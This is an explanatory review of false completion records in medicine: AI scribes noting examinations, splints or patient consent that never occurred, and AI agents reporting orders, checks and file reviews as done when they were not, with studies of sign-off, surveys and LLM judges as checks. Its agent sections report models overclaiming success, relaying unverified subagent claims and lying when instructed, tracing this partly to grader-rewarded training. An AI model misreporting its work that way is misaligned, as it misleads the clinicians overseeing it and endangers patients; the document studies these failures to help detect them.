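Advice can also be a safety check, because a patient who knows a drug's risks can watch for them. One clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and Scribe C recorded that the patient had been given this advice during the current visit. The same group of errors includes negative answers to questions that nobody asked. These also record a check that didn't happen, since "no chest pain" in a note implies that someone asked about chest pain.

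False records of prescriptions and splints misreport treatments rather than safety checks. In one consultation, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and Scribe C listed both as prescribed. In another, the clinician suggested a thumb spica, a type of splint, and then took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm." Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied." All 11 findings about the splint come from this one consultation.

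The definition of a check has to include who performs it, as one temperature reading shows. A patient took their own temperature at home and reported 37°C, but Scribe C entered it among the clinic's measurements as 13.7°C. A reader would probably catch such an absurd number. If the scribe had copied it correctly, the note would still have implied that someone at the clinic took the temperature, and that error would be much harder to see.

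Dividing the total number of findings in the table by 565 would not give a rate of false completions. Many findings repeat the same error, and some errors are repeated more than others. The 42 findings about examinations come from about 13 errors, and the 11 about the splint come from 2. The groups in the table also include some ordinary wrong values, and they may leave out false completions that the researchers placed in other groups or in none.

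The larger problem is that Fox and colleagues had no reliable record of which consultations were remote. They know of ten in which the transcript rules out an examination and at least one scribe recorded one, but they do not know how many other transcripts ruled one out and led to a correct note. The census therefore shows that two products made this error in at least ten consultations between them, but it cannot show how often a telephone call leads to an invented examination.

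### How the reviewer's instructions change the count

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their own strictness affected the result. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude review them again, changing only the instructions.

Under the original instructions, Claude had to reject a candidate error if it could be explained as a normal documentation convention, a justified clinical inference or something clinically unimportant, and to reject it when in doubt. Claude kept 9.3% of the candidates. Under the new instructions, Claude had to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. Claude kept 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

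The choice of model also mattered, though less. With the strict instructions, GPT-5.5 working alone kept 17.8% of the candidates and found an error in 54.8% of the notes. The researchers could therefore have reported errors in more than half of the notes, rather than one in three, if they had relied on that model alone.

The review instructions matter most for false completions. Of the 552 candidates from the pass that looked for plans or possibilities written as done or definite, 25 (4.5%) survived strict review, the lowest share for any type of error. (The table above has more findings of this kind because other passes also found them.) The share was 8.0% for invented examinations and highest, at 32.2%, for wrong doses and measurements. This is probably because a reviewer can check a dose directly against the transcript. "ECG today" could mean that someone did an ECG or that someone should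 do one, and a reviewer told to reject anything arguable will reject a candidate that depends on that interpretation.

With the lenient instructions, Claude kept at least 63% of the sampled candidates for every error type that had enough to analyse. If that held for all 552 candidates about plans, at least about 350 would have counted as errors, compared with 25.

Neither set of instructions works for counting false completions. The strict ones exclude conventions and inferences, which are how a terse note usually implies that a check took place. The lenient ones include matters of style. A better test would be to establish how a reader who knows the hospital's rules would understand the entry, and then check whether anything in the consultation supports that reading.

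One candidate that both models rejected shows the difference. A clinician had explained that a meningitis rash does not fade under pressure. The scribe recorded this as though the clinician had seen such a rash on the patient, whose documented rash did fade. The independent clinician judged this a real error. It would also fail the test above, because a reader would think someone had examined the patient's skin and found a sign of meningitis.

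Other research also shows that the measured error rate depends on what reviewers count as supported. Fox and colleagues cite research by a maker of documentation software in which the share of notes flagged for invented content fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers began to accept clinically reasonable inferences as supported. That standard may be fair for an ordinary summary, but it is dangerous for a safety check. It is often reasonable to infer that a doctor did the usual examination, so reviewers who accept that inference can miss notes that record an examination the doctor skipped.

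Rates can also differ because studies count different things. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025), a commentary on the risks of scribes, mentions reported error rates of about 1% to 3%. In the largest study of this type, 50 doctors labelled 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models, and 1.47% of the sentences contained invented content. As with the entries in Berdahl's study, a low rate per sentence can mean a high rate per note. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 45% of notes with 40 sentences would contain at least one, so the 1% to 3% range doesn't conflict with the 31.3% figure.

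### Staged consultations and real clinics

None of the scribes in the census had access to a patient record. This probably explains many of the invented names and some of the invented dates, since a hospital's software would normally supply the patient's details. Excluding both types of error lowers the share of notes with a verified finding from 31.3% to 24.8%. The effect of a record on false completions is less clear. A record that labelled the appointment as a telephone call might stop a scribe from writing up an examination, but a scribe could also copy an earlier examination from the record into the new note.

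The census by Fox and colleagues has no doctors' notes for comparison, so it cannot show whether scribes' notes are worse than doctors'. Its figures also cannot be compared with those of Berdahl and colleagues, who could not confirm nearly half of the examination entries in doctors' notes. Berdahl and colleagues counted entries and had observers in the room, while Fox and colleagues counted notes and had only transcripts, which miss silent examinations. Fox and colleagues do cite one direct comparison, in which a scribe vendor found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits. The vendor was judging its own product and relied on a single yes-or-no question, but the result suggests that doctors' notes also contain invented content, so the right baseline for judging scribes is not zero.

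Another reason for caution is that the researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject. They published their instructions to the models and the transcript evidence for all 618 findings, so outsiders can check whether the consultation supports each finding. But they withheld the notes because the vendors' terms restrict republication. They ran the full review only once, so nobody knows how much a repeat would differ. They advise against ranking the products because Scribe A received text while the others received audio. They also did not measure how many of the errors a doctor would have corrected before signing the notes.

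There is less evidence from real clinics. Avant, an Australian insurer that covers doctors against claims, has published a selection of scribe errors that doctors reported. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are 'frequent'* describes two of them. In one, the scribe recorded a neurological examination that never took place. In the other, it recorded a prescription for an oral contraceptive for a male patient. These reports confirm that such errors occur in practice, not only with actors and scripts. They can't show how common the errors are, because doctors can report only the ones they notice, they chose which of those to report, and Avant chose which reports to publish.

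Even a rare error could affect many records. Topaz and colleagues cite a health system whose doctors used scribes in more than 2.5 million visits over 14 months. If one note in a thousand recorded an examination that did not happen, that system would have about 2,500 such notes.

### Why a scribe writes up an act that did not happen

Fox and colleagues could see each product's inputs and outputs, but not the processing in between. Their examples therefore establish several patterns of error, but most explanations of those patterns are inferences.

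The scribes had only speech to work from. As Topaz and colleagues point out, they therefore miss body language and visible signs of distress. They also miss most of a physical examination, which a doctor may carry out with few words or none. To produce a full note, a scribe has to reconstruct the examination from remarks such as "deep breath in" or "that looks a bit red". Software that does this routinely may also record an examination when a patient on the telephone mentions a red rash. That would explain the invented examinations, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

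Giving scribes video as well as audio can reduce some errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study of simulated medication histories in which a scribe with video made almost none of the omissions that a scribe with audio alone made. Video ought to reduce invented examinations too, because it would show that the doctor never touched the patient, but this finding is only about facts missing from the note.

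The format of the note may also lead scribes to invent examinations. Medical notes usually have a heading for the physical examination, and a program that must produce text under every heading will put something there even when no examination took place. The census shows that scribes fill other gaps this way. When a patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy that nobody had mentioned. But Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes left a gap or marked something as unknown, so the census can't show whether scribes usually fill gaps.

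Scribe A produced twice as many notes as either of the other scribes from the same consultations, but none of the 42 findings about invented examinations came from it. At least some products can therefore avoid this error. Perhaps Scribe A's templates leave out the examination heading when there is nothing to report, or perhaps working from a transcript helped. However, all 53 findings in which the note left out the doctor's stated diagnosis came from Scribe A. A sparer format might reduce invented content but increase omissions. Running the same telephone calls through one product twice, with and without an examination heading, could test this.

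All three scribes recorded plans as completed actions, so the pattern is well documented. A likely cause is compression. Doctors plan aloud in long, conditional sentences, such as "we'll get an ECG if reception can find a slot", while notes use short phrases. A summary that drops "we'll" and "if" may be left with just "ECG", which the software may then tidy into "ECG performed". This is a guess about how the software works, but it fits the examples.

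There is much less evidence for missed retractions. Two products made this mistake with the thumb splint, but only in one consultation. Their notes included the name of the device but left out the word "not". Some of those notes also contradicted themselves, because they listed the splint as applied in one section and gave a different plan in another, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem without hearing the recording.

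Mishearing is an older fault of speech software, and it can cause harm. Topaz and colleagues describe a report in which "normal vascular flow" became "no vascular flow" and the patient had an unnecessary procedure. But mishearing changes a word or a number, so it does not explain a whole section of findings from an examination that nobody did.

AI scribes may record steps that did not happen because language models learn what a note normally contains. The clearest evidence comes from radiology. Radiologists usually compare a new chest X-ray with the patient's previous one, so their reports are full of phrases such as "unchanged since the last study". Programs trained on these reports reproduced the phrases even when given a single image and no earlier scan, which implied a comparison that had not taken place.

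In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022), Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar described how AI-generated reports refer to earlier scans that don't exist, and traced the error to comparisons in the training reports. They used language models to remove these comparisons from a large public collection of chest X-ray reports, then retrained a report generator on the cleaned text. The generator selected text from old reports, so it could copy a comparison directly. Newer programs compose their own sentences but make the same error. In 2024, Banerjee and colleagues further trained such a program to prefer reports without these references, and the number of lines that mentioned absent scans fell roughly three- to fivefold. The program received the same kind of input before and after, so the change must have come from the further training.

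Scribes may learn to make these errors in the same way. A model trained on notes from face-to-face visits will learn that a note about a rash has an examination section. It could also learn from notes in which doctors recorded examinations they had not done. This is speculative, because the radiology programs worked from images, not speech, and the census does not cover how the three vendors trained their products.

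### A disputed record of consent at Sharp HealthCare

California law generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, so a clinician there who uses an AI scribe has to tell the patient about the recording and get consent. A lawsuit in San Diego alleges that a patient's chart falsely recorded that this had happened. The reports below give mostly the patient's side, and no court had tested the claim when they were published.

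In April 2025, the company Abridge announced that Sharp HealthCare, the largest health system in San Diego, was adopting its AI scribe (Abridge, 2025). Jose Saucedo had a routine physical examination at a Sharp clinic that July. According to his complaint, nobody told him that the scribe was recording or asked for his consent. He later read in his notes that he had been "advised" of the recording and had "consented".

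He sued on 26 November 2025, according to *New class action targets healthcare AI recordings*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, a trade report in Becker's Hospital Review based on a copy of the complaint, also dates the filing to late November.

If Saucedo is right, the entry is a false completion in the strictest sense. It concerns a named patient and a step with a definite deadline, since consent has to come before the recording. But the reports leave open who or what wrote it. De Marco's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* reports that, according to the suit, Abridge's software inserted the statements automatically. Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent* quotes the complaint as accusing the defendants of using "boilerplate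 language" without a reliable process for obtaining consent. Both could be true if the software added a fixed sentence to each note. "Boilerplate" sounds more like a template than text a language model composed from the visit.

The remedy depends on whether a model or a template produced the consent statement. A model's statement might be wrong in some notes and absent from others, so the hospital would have to look for the errors one by one. A template would put the same sentence in every note, whether or not the clinician had asked, and someone could switch it off in an afternoon. Fisher Phillips advise businesses to switch off any automatic statement of consent and require a person to confirm consent separately. The suit's estimate is that more than 100,000 patients could belong to the class, but this is the number Sharp may have recorded and does not show how many charts contain a false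 statement.

A scribe also can't reliably document consent, even when everyone follows the rules. If the clinician asks before switching on the recording, as the law requires, the answer isn't recorded, so any line about consent in the scribe's draft must come from a template, a setting or a guess. The recording can't show afterwards whether the clinician asked, because the question would be missing either way. A separate record is more useful. Sisson reports in *Does AI belong in the exam room?* that UC San Diego Health, which uses a different scribe, obtains written consent every year and asks everyone in the room again at each visit.

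Sharp has declined to discuss the case, which was still open when EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* covered a later suit. That suit is against two other Californian health systems that also used Abridge, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. TechTarget reports that the plaintiffs say they received no clear notice of the recording.

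## AI agents that report orders and checks as done

A doctor who relies on a clinical agent's work often sees only its final message. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, tested agents with a simple design, in which a program runs a language model in a loop:

1. The model receives a task, such as checking Mrs Hale's potassium and ordering a replacement if it is low.
2. It writes a request to read part of the record, for example her recent potassium results. The program sends the request to the record system and adds the reply to the text the model sees next.
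3. To place an order, the model writes a different kind of request, which names the patient, the drug and the dose. If the system accepts it, it creates the order and returns a copy.
4. The loop ends when the model writes a final message instead of another request.

The model receives only the parts of the record that it requests. Its final message is generated text like any other, and nothing in the loop checks that message against the earlier requests and replies.

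A hospital can limit an agent to reading, let it draft orders for a doctor to sign, or let it submit orders itself. Requiring a signature gives the doctor a chance to catch a wrong dose, but it protects much less against a missing order, because the doctor has nothing to sign if the agent never drafted one. Liu and colleagues let their agents submit orders directly, but only to a test system loaded with altered copies of real patients' records.

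### One potassium order, four runs

Suppose a doctor asks an agent four times to read Mrs Hale's latest potassium result and order a replacement if it is low. Each run ends with the same message: "Potassium reviewed and low. Replacement ordered."

| Run | Agent reads the result | Agent sends the order | System's reply to the order | Order on file | False part of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
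| All steps done | Yes | Yes | Accepted | Yes | None |
| Check skipped | No | Yes | Accepted | Yes | "Potassium reviewed and low" |
| Order never sent | Yes | No | None | No | "Replacement ordered" |
| Order rejected | Yes | Yes | Error, dose unit missing | No | "Replacement ordered" |

The doctor can't tell from the message which of these runs took place. In the last three, the message overstates what the agent did, a mismatch that Xu and colleagues define formally.

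If the agent skipped the check, the pharmacist who receives the order might still look up the result himself. But if the agent never sent the order, or the system rejected it, the pharmacist receives nothing. Mrs Hale's potassium stays low, and the error may go unnoticed until her next blood test.

An auditor can use the log to tell the four runs apart, but has to look in different places. The skipped check shows up as a missing lookup, and the unsent order as a missing request. The rejected order shows up only in the system's reply, because the request itself looks correct.

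Some tests of clinical agents have ignored the record system's reply to an order. *MedAgentBench* (2025) has 300 tasks that clinicians wrote for a simulated record system with 100 patients. Its original scoring checked the content of an order request without carrying it out, so it could not tell whether the system would accept the order.

### Missing and duplicate orders in clinical tests

Liu and colleagues did check the record, using scripts that searched after each run for the orders the agent should have created. They adapted their 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and the tasks took 27 software calls on average. The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2026, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and only 28% on all three attempts.

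The researchers then compared the failures of GPT-5.5 with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When either model failed to carry out an action, it had usually written the correct action in its note but never created the order. This resembles the run in which the agent never sent Mrs Hale's potassium order. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of these notes falsely recorded the action as done ("potassium started") and how many only planned it ("start potassium"). A hurried reader could take either wording to mean that the order exists.

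Agents also had reading failures, most often because they never requested the information they needed. Opus 4.6 sometimes contradicted the chart. In one case, it said a patient was not taking a type of stomach-acid drug when the chart listed one.

A record system's reply can also fail to show whether an order went through. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) added faults to tasks from *MedAgentBench*, such as temporary errors, out-of-date results and data from the wrong patient. In two of the faults, the agent sends an order and gets the same reply, that the outcome is unknown, but the system has saved the order in only one of them.

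When a potassium order returns an error, an agent may assume it went through and report an order that doesn't exist, or send it again and create a duplicate. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a rule to retry after errors led to duplicates in 51 of the 60 runs where the system had already saved the order, compared with 5 without the rule. The safe response is to check the record before reporting the order or resending it.

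Zhan and colleagues tested nine model setups by adding faults to tasks that each had solved without them. The agents then failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs. A run counted as a failure whether or not the agent admitted the problem, so these figures don't measure how often agents falsely reported a task as done. The models were small, and larger commercial ones may cope better.

The researchers also built MedGuard, a program that sits between the agent and the record system. Before an order goes out, MedGuard lists any matching orders already on file. If the record system's reply is unclear, MedGuard lists them again. One new match means the system saved the order. If there are no new matches, MedGuard should send the order once more, and if there are several, it treats the outcome as unresolved.

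In runs where the system had already saved the order, no setup with MedGuard created a duplicate. MedGuard also worked better than giving agents a written checklist for verifying their work. Qwen3.5-9B handled 53.8% of the faulty runs correctly without help, 51.2% with the checklist and 71.8% with MedGuard. For Ministral-3-8B, the figures were 49.0%, 59.9% and 79.4%.

But MedGuard depends on saved orders being visible immediately. When the researchers hid saved orders from the next lookup, all four models tested with MedGuard failed all 60 runs. This is a serious limitation for hospitals whose systems take time to pass orders to one another. Some models also made more forbidden changes to the record with MedGuard than without it. For Phi-4-mini, the number rose from 22 to 71 in 202 runs that required an action, so fewer duplicates did not make that agent safer overall.

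### False success in customer service

Neither clinical study counted how often agents falsely claimed success. Advani did so for customer service agents, using 9,876 public logs from a test called tau2-bench. The agents, built on eight model families, served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

A run failed if the final database did not match what the task required. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the wording of the agent's closing message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. In a manual check of 200 messages, the human labels matched the automatic ones 91.5% of the time.

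| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success (% of failures) | Honest failure (% of failures) | Ambiguous (% of failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45 | 38 | 17 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47 | 28 | 24 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3 | 79 | 18 |

These percentages describe failed runs, but a person reading an agent's message doesn't yet know whether the run failed. She needs to know how often a claim of success is false. Agents falsely claimed success in 616 runs, and 8,146 runs succeeded. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false.

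Agents reported between 13% (GPT-5.2) and 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview) of failures as successes. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in these runs it tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The low figure for telecom is the most interesting result for anyone designing a safeguard. In that domain, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, while in the other two only the agent could. A customer who can see that her phone still has no signal can contradict an agent that claims to have fixed it. However, the 3% represents only 15 cases from a single domain, and fixing a phone differs from processing a refund in many other ways. Advani therefore offers independent checking only as a hypothesis to explain the difference.

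Advani found the same error in AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps for shopping, music and payments. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs in which they recorded a status. That figure excludes 3,120 runs with no recorded status, and two agent designs that recorded success every time they finished. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. False successes typically came from agents that read a lot of data but changed nothing, like the agent that reads Mrs Hale's potassium and never sends the order.

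None of these runs involved a patient or a health record, so the percentages do not indicate how often a clinical agent would make the same error.

### Language models as judges of the logs

A hospital might try to catch false reports with an LLM judge, a language model that checks another model's log for errors. Advani tested five such judges on 295 of the customer-service logs, using several sets of instructions, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

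The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, which the agent had not seen. On AppWorld, where judges had to separate false successes from honest failures, the best score was 0.54.

Advani's explanation is that confident language misleads the judges. Three of the judges rated runs with confident closing messages as more complete than runs with messages admitting failure, whatever the outcome. But this can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, and the other four judges still scored between 0.52 and 0.56.

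A much simpler program did better. It learned from labelled examples which words and phrases tend to appear in false successes, and it scored 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged the most suspect 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of its flags were false alarms, and its score fell below 0.7 when it was trained on airline logs and tested on retail logs, or the reverse. A hospital would therefore need its own labelled examples.

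### Claims to have read files

Many safety checks consist of reading something, such as a blood result or an old allergy letter. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents claim to have read files they never opened. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as vetting a set of mathematical proofs or checking a payments program before its release. All the tools worked. The researchers asked each agent to report how it had scoped the review.

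The researchers counted a file as read if even one line that appeared in no other file had reached the agent. Even by this generous test, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. In another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in only 19.6% did it disclose the gap. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader, through either a false claim or silence, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

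Smyth and colleagues had planted faults in the material, and runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. The hospital equivalent would be an agent that reports reviewing all of a patient's old letters without opening the one about her penicillin reaction.

Some agents could pass part of the work to helper agents. When the researchers required this in a separate experiment with six models, the agents more often opened every file. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete misled the reader, depending on the model.

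The rates are high partly because the researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, since simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the error. They also relied on a language model to judge what the agent claimed in each report, although software determined from the logs which files the agent had opened.

### False claims in real programming work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports on ordinary work instead of test tasks. They took 435 reports from logs that programmers had chosen to share and compared each with the record of what the agent had done. In 162 reports (37.2%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. The researchers' published accuracy figures imply that roughly one in five individual claims was unfaithful.

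They also classified 339 claims that the agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Only 13 misreported which actions the agent had taken or when. In 69% of the claims, the agent had taken a real action but overstated what it achieved. In one case, an agent reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it cited had tested the old version.

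These proportions cover only errors that users noticed, and a program that still crashes is easier to notice than a file that nobody opened. They still suggest that a hospital should watch for more than invented actions. For example, an agent might truthfully report that it sent a potassium order, then add that Mrs Hale "is now on replacement" when no nurse has given her a dose.

Yang and colleagues had more success using a language model as a checker than Advani did. They gave GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, each report and the log behind it, and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When they added guidance based on the error types they had identified, it found 87.0%, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

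The newer model and the claim-by-claim method may both have helped, but the two studies also used different standards for what was true. Advani used the final state of the database, while Yang and colleagues used human judgments based on the same logs that the checker read. Their checker was therefore never tested on errors that the logs didn't show. If a hospital's system accepts an order and then loses it, a checker that reads only the log would probably miss the error, however good its model is.

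### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

According to the same researchers, Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In Mrs Hale's case, a helper agent could wrongly report that her potassium had been checked, and the main agent could repeat this to the doctor. The main agent's log would then contain the false claim, so an auditor would also need the helper's log.

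In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often lies when instructed to in the system prompt, the standing instructions written by whoever deploys it. This differs from falsely claiming an action without being told to, but it matters to hospitals that buy agents from a vendor. A standing instruction to end every order with "recent results reviewed" would work like the compulsory tick boxes that nurses and doctors already face.

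### Why agents report work they did not do

One explanation is that when a system confirms it has received a request, the agent takes this to mean the job is done. Yang and colleagues found 56 claims in which an agent treated an intermediate step or a limited test as proof that something worked. This kind of mistake could explain a report that Mrs Hale has a potassium order when the system accepted the request but failed to save it. It cannot explain a report about an order the agent never sent or a file it never opened, because there was no confirmation to misread.

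Agents may also lose track of what they have done in long tasks, though this does not seem to be the main cause of false reports. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and early steps may drop out or get less attention as the log grows. But Smyth and colleagues made sure that the files in each task would fit within every model's limit. In AppWorld, false successes made up 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest, whereas the share should rise with difficulty if length were the main cause. Lost context may still contribute, since a model can overlook text within that limit.

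Training is the explanation that covers the most cases. Developers adjust their models by rewarding outputs that score well with human or automated graders. A grader that sees only the final report may score "all files reviewed" higher than "I read 30 of the 40 files." Over many rounds, the model would learn to write the first kind of report whether or not it had done the work, which can take many more steps than writing the report.

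Some evidence points to training as a cause. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The models in Advani's study also differed widely on the same tests, which suggests that training matters, though they did not all fail on the same tasks.

To address the problem with o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews were misleading. The explanation could still hold, because the file reviews were tedious but possible, and a model might learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped early. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training caused the errors they measured. A direct test would train two copies of a model on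 the same long tasks and reward only one of them for honestly reporting unfinished work.

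## What clinicians, second checkers and patients can catch

Liability for a note drafted by an AI scribe gives a doctor a good reason to look for false entries, but it doesn't guarantee that she can find them. Fox and colleagues describe the usual reassurance about AI scribes, which is that a clinician signs every note. The law relies on the same idea. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ambient AI in primary care* that clinicians in the UK and Australia remain liable for what the record contains, even if software drafted it.

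### What sign-off depends on

For a signature to stop a false completion, four things have to go right:

1. The signer knows whether the act took place.
2. She reads the sentence that reports it.
3. She notices that the sentence is false.
4. She corrects it before anyone acts on it.

Call these steps K, R, N and C. The chance that sign-off stops a given false entry is then

P(K) × P(R | K) × P(N | K, R) × P(C | K, R, N)

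where the bar means "given that the earlier steps went right". If each step works 90% of the time, the product is about 66%, so a third of false entries would get through even though every step usually works. The 90% is an invented figure, and the real ones probably vary a great deal between a scribe's note and an agent's report.

Signers know most about what was done if they did the work themselves and sign soon afterwards. An hour after seeing Mrs Hale, her admitting doctor knew that they had not discussed allergies. Memory becomes less reliable as the day goes on. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a 16-week trial in which 100 clinicians at Australian outpatient clinics could use a scribe. One doctor, who had been in the room, could not place a long passage in the draft: "I don't know whether it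 actually happened or not happened."

A visit is harder to verify from memory when several people do the work. Staff in the same trial reported that the scribe had invented weights and blood pressures. In many clinics a nurse takes these measurements before the doctor arrives, so a doctor who sees an unfamiliar blood pressure in the draft may reasonably assume the nurse took it.

A doctor usually has no memory of a clinical agent's work to check its report against. Her signature then adds nothing unless she looks for evidence that the work was done, which takes longer than signing.

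The second step requires the doctor to read the draft. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue that sign-off works only if the reviewer is competent and the review happens, and that published evidence establishes neither. Most studies of scribes have measured time and workload instead. Raka and colleagues are especially worried about trainees. They cite an evaluation at five academic health centres in which clinicians who adopted scribes saved an average of 13 minutes for every 8 hours of scheduled time, while resident physicians, who are still in training, saved 94 minutes. The residents presumably saved much of that time by typing less, but they could have saved some of it by reading less.

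Doctors might skim drafts because checking them takes time. *For the Record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Of the 141 general practitioners (GPs) in Blease's survey who used scribes, 92 saw at least 26 patients a day. By a rough calculation, editing 26 drafts at that rate would take nearly two hours. One doctor in the Australian trial complained that double-checking a draft could take as long as writing the note.

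### What users report, and what they cannot report

Blease and colleagues surveyed GPs in August 2025. Of the 141 who used a scribe, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation, and 14% rated the errors they saw as significant to critical. Many seemed to take reviewing seriously, since 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, but 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The doctors who corrected few notes may have had better drafts or read them less carefully, and we can't tell which from the survey.

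In the Australian trial, 43 of the 100 clinicians answered the staff survey. About 20 of them (47%) reported invented content, and about four of those 20 said it was frequent. Besides the weights and blood pressures, the inventions included drug allergies and investigations that nobody had discussed. Half of the trial's clinicians used the scribe in two or fewer consultations a week, so some of those who reported no inventions had few chances to see one.

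These surveys are useful evidence that doctors do find errors. They can't show how many errors doctors miss, because a doctor reports only what she noticed:

reported error rate = true error rate × share of errors noticed

Suppose two doctors use the same AI scribe, and 30% of its drafts contain a mistake. The first doctor notices nine in ten of these mistakes and reports errors in 27% of her notes. The second notices one in three and reports errors in 10%. A hospital that relied on the second doctor's survey answer would think the software much safer than it is. If doctors noticed fewer mistakes as they came to trust the scribe, the survey results would improve even if the drafts did not.

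Ratings of individual notes have the same weakness. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Hawaii that relied on clinicians to audit their own notes for safety. The clinicians rated 494 of more than 25,600 notes and gave 86.6% of them one of the top two scores for accuracy. They left 21.1% unedited, but an unedited note may be perfect or may contain an error the reviewer overlooked. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a hospital pilot in which 31 physicians rated 356 of 7,545 notes.

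The Hawaii pilot also shows how far self-reports can differ from measurements. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 clinicians said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours. Afterwards, only 6 said so. But software logs for the 45 most frequent users showed that work outside normal hours fell by only 3.6 minutes a day, which could be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups are not identical, but if doctors can misjudge their own working hours by this much, their impressions of how many errors they catch should be treated with some caution.

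Comparing drafts with signed notes avoids relying on memory, though *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* says few studies have done this with real notes. Memon and colleagues compared 21 notes and found that clinicians kept 58% of the draft text word for word. This method measures how much doctors changed, so a false "chest clear" that the doctor left alone counts as text that needed no correction.

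### Reviewing drafts with known errors

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 20 primary care doctors used AI drafts to answer simulated patient messages. The researchers planted errors in four of the drafts to measure how many the doctors would miss. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the flawed version without changing a word.

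Two of the planted errors were false statements and two were omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors caught both kinds at roughly the same rate. This is discouraging for false completions, because it suggests that a false statement on the page is no easier to spot than a missing one. But the doctors were answering messages about events they had not witnessed, which is closer to approving an agent's work than to signing a note on a patient they had just seen. A doctor with a fresh memory of the visit would probably do better.

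Clinicians can still miss errors when they have the full source. *CARE* (2026) tested a system that flags possible errors in AI summaries of medical text. In a small experiment, three clinicians edited summaries with the flags and source documents available, but they removed or rewrote only 56% of the sentences that contained invented content. The flags did help with omissions, covering 56.7% of the true ones, and the clinicians found another 22.3% themselves. All three clinicians were co-authors and the summaries came from research benchmarks, so these numbers are only a first indication of what happens in a clinic.

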